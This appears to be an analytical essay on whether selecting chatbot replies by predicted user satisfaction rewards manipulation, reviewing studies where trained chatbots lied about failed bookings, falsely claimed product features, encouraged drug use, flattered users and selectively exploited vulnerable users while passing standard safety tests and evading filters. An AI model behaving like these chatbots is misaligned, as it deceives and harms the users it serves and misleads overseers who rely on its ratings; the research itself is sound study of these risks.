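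Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give each member of the ensemble a weight and learn the weights from examples with known true rewards. A weight can be negative, so the system can favour answers that a consistently wrong evaluator rates low. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using an artificial evaluator that was wrong at a chosen rate. The system followed the evaluator when it was mostly right, and when it was mostly wrong, the system gained accuracy by treating the evaluator's top-rated answer as less likely to be correct.

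They also pooled four small language models to select answers to school mathematics problems from up to 200 drafts per problem. Accuracy tended to rise more steadily with the number of drafts than when a single model did the selecting, partly because the method identified the strongest model in the pool. When the drafts came from a model that solved 44% of problems by itself, the method learned to give the most weight to the model that solved 82%.

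Wang and colleagues needed only 200 examples for each of these calibrations because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. Survey answers depend mostly on the rest of a person's life, so 200 of them would reveal almost nothing about which evaluator to trust. For an impact evaluator, it may be more practical to use an ensemble to combine different sources of labels, such as therapists' choices, users' ratings and later regret. These sources have different biases, so a draft's high score on all of them is less likely to result from the bias of any one.

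### A second evaluator never used for selection

An operator can also check the selected replies with a second evaluator that isn't used to select them. The second evaluator scores the replies that the system would send when choosing from, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts. If the selecting evaluator's scores keep rising with the number of drafts while the second evaluator's scores level off or fall, the system is probably choosing replies that the selecting evaluator overrates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model served as the second evaluator.

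The check is useful only to the extent that the two evaluators differ. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. A second copy trained on the same labels would not detect any bias in those labels, so the checking evaluator should use different labels and preferably a different base model.

The second evaluator also has to stay out of the selection of drafts. An operator who notices that it disagrees with the first will be tempted to add it to the score, but then a draft can be selected because both evaluators overrate it. Using the second evaluator to choose between four values of n is much safer, because that choice carries at most two bits of information and applies equally to every message.

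Of all these remedies, this one is the easiest to use when benefit appears weeks later, because the operator can measure the benefit in the users themselves. The operator gives some consenting users the only draft generated and others the highest-scoring of four or sixteen drafts, then compares the groups' well-being a month later. This requires only group averages, not a prediction for each reply. But detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in well-being would take about 157,000 people in each group. A large service could do this for a few settings a year, and it would discover a fall in benefit only after users in the affected group had received worse replies for a month.

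## Whether scoring effects on people rewards manipulating them

A more accurate evaluator should reduce over-optimisation, which comes from the evaluator's mistakes, but it may do nothing to prevent manipulation. If the score depends on what the user will later believe, feel or report, a reply can score well by changing those beliefs, feelings or reports instead of helping the user. Even an evaluator that predicts these effects perfectly will give such a reply a high score.

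Suppose the evaluator predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how glad the worried user will be, a month later, to have received a given reply. After the questioning draft, most users raise the subject with their partner. Some couples settle the matter and others split up, and users rate the reply 6.5 on average (the figures here are invented). After the comforting draft, most users stop asking. They get used to never meeting their partner's friends, come to feel that it doesn't matter, and rate the reply 8 on average. The evaluator predicts both averages correctly, so the system sends the comforting draft.

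Some of these users may be better off, since people can have good reasons to want less. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulation by AI assistants, cites a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. By that definition, a reply that explains why some people keep their friends and partners apart would not be manipulative, but one that soothes the user until they stop thinking about the question might be. Both could lead to an answer of 8, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Selection can favour the soothing reply even if the generator writes such replies only occasionally and without any intention to manipulate.

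Manipulation is also harder to detect than ordinary over-optimisation. When Nie and colleagues released the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot characters, a reward model trained on user traffic had preferred its replies more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell in the live test. The team concluded from this mismatch that they had over-optimised, and decided to keep that figure below 65% in future. Manipulation may produce no such mismatch, because the users' answers really do improve.

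### Preferences that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They represent a person by a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's action a can change θ as well as the outside world. The value of the action is R_θ(a), so the same action can have a different value for the same person after θ changes.

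In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, and each step counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps is worth

−100 + 100(H − 1).

The total is zero for two steps and positive for three or more. A system that maximises the total will convert Bob, even though he objects at the start.

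Surveying people a month later strengthens the incentive to manipulate them, because they judge everything by the preferences they have at the end. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so a single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, and it is a serious objection to training an evaluator on users' judgments in hindsight.

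Asking sooner doesn't reliably help. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show a user clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, and one that looks further ahead avoids it. With Bob, however, looking further ahead makes the conversion worthwhile for the system. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the change from one to the other cannot be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change.

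The analysis assumes that the system knows how the person would judge every action in every state, so better prediction would not remove the problem. Someone still has to decide which version of Bob should count, and the numbers don't determine the choice. The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise at first and comes to love it, and many people would then want the system to persist.

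### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot rewarded for users' approval would learn to exploit them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated.

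The experiments used four settings. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions. In the booking setting, the tool failed, but the user couldn't see that. The users liked replies that supported what they already wanted to do, and disliked being told that a booking had failed.

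Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target vulnerable users when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

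Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot trained with this filtering stopped lying about the booking but talked users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

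Public tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence.

These results are also relevant to the veto, although the filter removed training data rather than live replies. GPT-4o-mini was good at recognising open encouragement of drug use, so a live veto would probably have blocked it, but it was much less reliable at recognising subtle nudging.

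The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of it were unrealistic, such as users who reliably had a good experience after a harmful choice. The models are also old. The researchers argue that the results would apply even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies, which seems plausible. There is some evidence that people don't rate an adviser lower for working against them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that participants chose the worse option five- to eightfold, but participants still rated them as helpful. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the affirming chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

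### A follow-up with eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Only half the simulated users rewarded short-sighted advice. A separate language model scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers measured the gap in scores between the two groups.

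| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and the largest gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| Advice on a first harmful action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. When the researchers told the models in the second setting that they were therapists, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. They attribute these results to larger models being better both at responding to explicit reasons for caution and at noticing hints that someone wants approval, such as the worried user's request for reassurance.

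Safety training reduced the exploitation of therapy users. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. In the training that led to this exploitation, a model learns only from replies it already writes, so safety training protects users by making harmful replies rare from the start. But a model's initial replies did not reveal whether it would later become harmful.

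In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings, and some models earned high ratings while doing little harm. Scoring replies by the user's reaction therefore favours manipulation only when a manipulative reply scores higher than the honest alternatives. These users were also simulated, and a second language model often disagreed with the one that rated the replies, so the results may not carry over to real people.

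### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

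The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these causes, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

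Before release, automated tests found no serious problem, and users in a small live test liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response. The live test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with a signal it had trained the model to increase. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when live tests go well.

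In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to resent, as looking further ahead helps with clickbait, but it would not help with influence that users come to approve of, as Bob does once converted.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

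A user can also give a high rating because the chatbot has misled them about what will happen. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes to remove the incentive to mislead by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

They distinguish two ways to estimate the utility U that a user will get from acting on advice:

foresight value = E[U], using the user's beliefs after the conversation

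hindsight value = E[U], using the beliefs of a separate world model.

The world model is a language model that simulates what happens after the user acts. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if what it said doesn't affect how the world model predicts outcomes.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on shopping. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

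In one case, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the table did not list its resolution. If B lacks 8K, buying C has a utility of 1, A 0.77 and B −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. To use invented figures, suppose the customer was 95% sure that B had 8K, while a world model's estimate is 20%. Buying B then has a foresight value of 0.9 and a hindsight value of −0.6.

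The training procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything, after each conversation.
3. The world model reveals whether each purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences.

With immediate feedback, the customer chooses between the stores without step 3. Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility fell to −0.71, which is worse for customers than buying nothing. After training with simulated outcomes, the average rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Using the chatbot's own small model as the world model still gave a utility of 0.12, so the simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate.

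Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the newer Llama 3 with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and chose questions to ask the chatbot. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
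| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so an operator who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

### Why the simulated outcome must ignore the reply

The protection depends on leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions. If they include the false claim that option B has 8K, the world model is more likely to simulate a television with 8K, and the claim is rewarded again. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can influence what the customer buys but not how the purchase turns out. The chatbot may still earn more reward by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates, but this is ordinary over-optimisation, which better information about the products would reduce.

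The method also missed harm that the simulated outcome did not reveal. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only A did. The customer learned that A met the requirement and had no reason to complain, but the utility was 0.81 instead of 1 because B was cheaper.

Personal advice is harder to separate from its outcome. Whether the worried user's partner is willing to commit depends mostly on the partner, so a world model could estimate it without using the reply. But how the user will feel about the relationship in a month depends partly on the reply. A simulation in which the user hasn't read the reply leaves out much of its effect, but if the simulated user has read it, a reply that persuades them to want less can still score well.

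RLHS also defines utility with the user's preferences held fixed, and the researchers gave the study's participants their requirements. The method therefore addresses false expectations, but neither the theory nor the study covers what happens when a chatbot changes what someone wants.

### What selection does without training

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator, so the training results probably overstate how much manipulation selection would produce with the same model. In most settings in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot almost never behaved harmfully before training, so there would have been few manipulative drafts to select. A few rounds of training made them common.

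When some drafts are manipulative, selection can make sending one much more likely. Suppose 1% of drafts are manipulative and the evaluator always scores them highest. Choosing the best of 16 drafts then sends a manipulative one 15% of the time. Over a conversation with ten replies, the chance of sending at least one is 80%, compared with 10% without selection. If only one draft in 10,000 is manipulative, the chance over ten replies with selection is about 1.6%.

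These figures are based on a constant share of manipulative drafts, but that share may rise during a conversation. The generator tends to continue in the manner of the replies already sent, which are part of its input. The user's questions can change too, because someone who has accepted one comforting reply may assume in the next question that all is well.

How often a model drafts manipulative replies depends on the service. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates varied widely between scenarios and prompts, and that the most extreme rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation. Models also ranked differently from task to task. An operator would therefore have to measure the rate on messages like those its own users send.

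Selection can also target vulnerable people without training the generator. An evaluator that predicts each user's reaction will score a flattering draft highest for the users on whom flattery works. If flattery works on 2% of users, and 1% of drafts are manipulative as before, best-of-16 sends a manipulative reply in 0.3% of cases. More than half of random samples of 200 replies would contain no manipulative replies. An operator would be more likely to find the problem by checking the replies whose predicted effect differs most between users.

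Selection becomes part of training if the operator trains the generator on the selected replies, as Nie and colleagues did. They did not use their predictions of users' reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and they say how to do this well is an open question. Retraining the evaluator on users' later reactions carries a similar risk even if the generator never changes, because the evaluator can learn which kinds of influence are effective.

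### Choosing which preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system that can influence preferences. Each objective either rewards some unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. The table applies them to Bob before he has seen any conspiracy theories.

| How the objective judges the system | What it favours for Bob | Main weakness |
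|---|---|---|
| By his preferences at each step | Converting him | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| By his preferences at the end | Converting him | Ignores his earlier objections |
| By his preferences at the start | Leaving him alone | Can lock in harmful preferences |
| By the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaving him alone | Gives up on improving them |
| By his preferences at each step, with no shifts allowed | Leaving him alone | Often permits only inaction |
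| By his current preferences, one step ahead | Leaving him alone | Can favour clickbait |
| By one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| By whether every version of him prefers it to inaction | Leaving him alone | Often permits only inaction |

One fix is to score only effects that don't come from changing the user's preferences. The simplest version scores each reply by what the user wants at the start. But the worried user wants reassurance tonight, so this may favour the comforting draft. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that serves those initial preferences would encourage that thinking, even if Charlie would have come to question it.

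Judging by initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into becoming a poet and keep him from quitting. An evaluator could avoid preferences and score facts instead, such as whether the user knows where they stand with their partner. Such a score is harder to game, but it leaves out much of what people want from advice.

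### Penalising changes and asking for approval

A second repair subtracts a penalty for any predicted change in the user's preferences. In the example with the worried user, the comforting draft scores 8 and the questioning draft 6.5. Suppose the comforting draft shifts preferences by 1 point, because users come to want less, and the questioning draft shifts them by 2, because many users realise that they want more. With a penalty equal to the shift, the scores become 7 and 4.5, so the comforting draft's lead grows from 1.5 to 2.5. The penalty depends only on the size of the shift, so it doesn't distinguish soothing someone out of a concern from helping them understand it.

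Like any measure of impact, the penalty also needs a baseline, so the operator has to decide what counts as no influence. Forbidding all influence avoids some difficult judgments about which kinds are acceptable, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the system with nothing to do.

An evaluator that penalises signs of flattery might reject a reply that tells the user kindly that they are in the wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a language model rewrote people's comments on others' behaviour to sound more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time but scored much higher on measures of flattery. The penalty might also miss effective manipulation. A study with 10,101 participants, cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

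A third repair is to check whether the user approves, on reflection, of how they have changed. But the reply may have produced that approval. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up satisfied with eating badly. If asked afterwards, she would say the assistant had done well.

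Asking beforehand is better in this respect. A user could say they want help thinking through a relationship but don't want to be talked into accepting less. The opt-in roles that Anderson and colleagues propose could record choices like this, although no user can foresee every way advice might change them. An evaluator could instead try to predict what the user would want if they were better informed, but then someone has to decide what "better informed" means, and the user can't check the answer.

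Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This would protect Bob, but it can rule out useful advice whenever one version objects. That would be less of a problem in a best-of-n system, which could reject drafts that fail the test. If none passed, it could send an ordinary reply that explains what is known and leaves the decision to the user. The test would still depend on predicting what each version of the user would think.

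Gârbacea (2026) is more optimistic. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* accepts that models which adapt to individuals could manipulate them, but argues that safety limits shared by all users would make the risk manageable. Such limits can forbid false claims and encouragement to take drugs, but they are less likely to stop subtler influence. In the booking experiment, a filter removed the lying but not the attempts to talk users out of travelling, and the comforting draft might not break any rule.

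An operator can at least test for influence separately from satisfaction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The experiments recorded models' manipulative behaviour and changes in participants' beliefs and real-stakes decisions. A chatbot service could also run a randomised comparison of selected and unselected replies and test how well users understand their situation. It could ask the worried user, for example, what their partner has actually said about the future.
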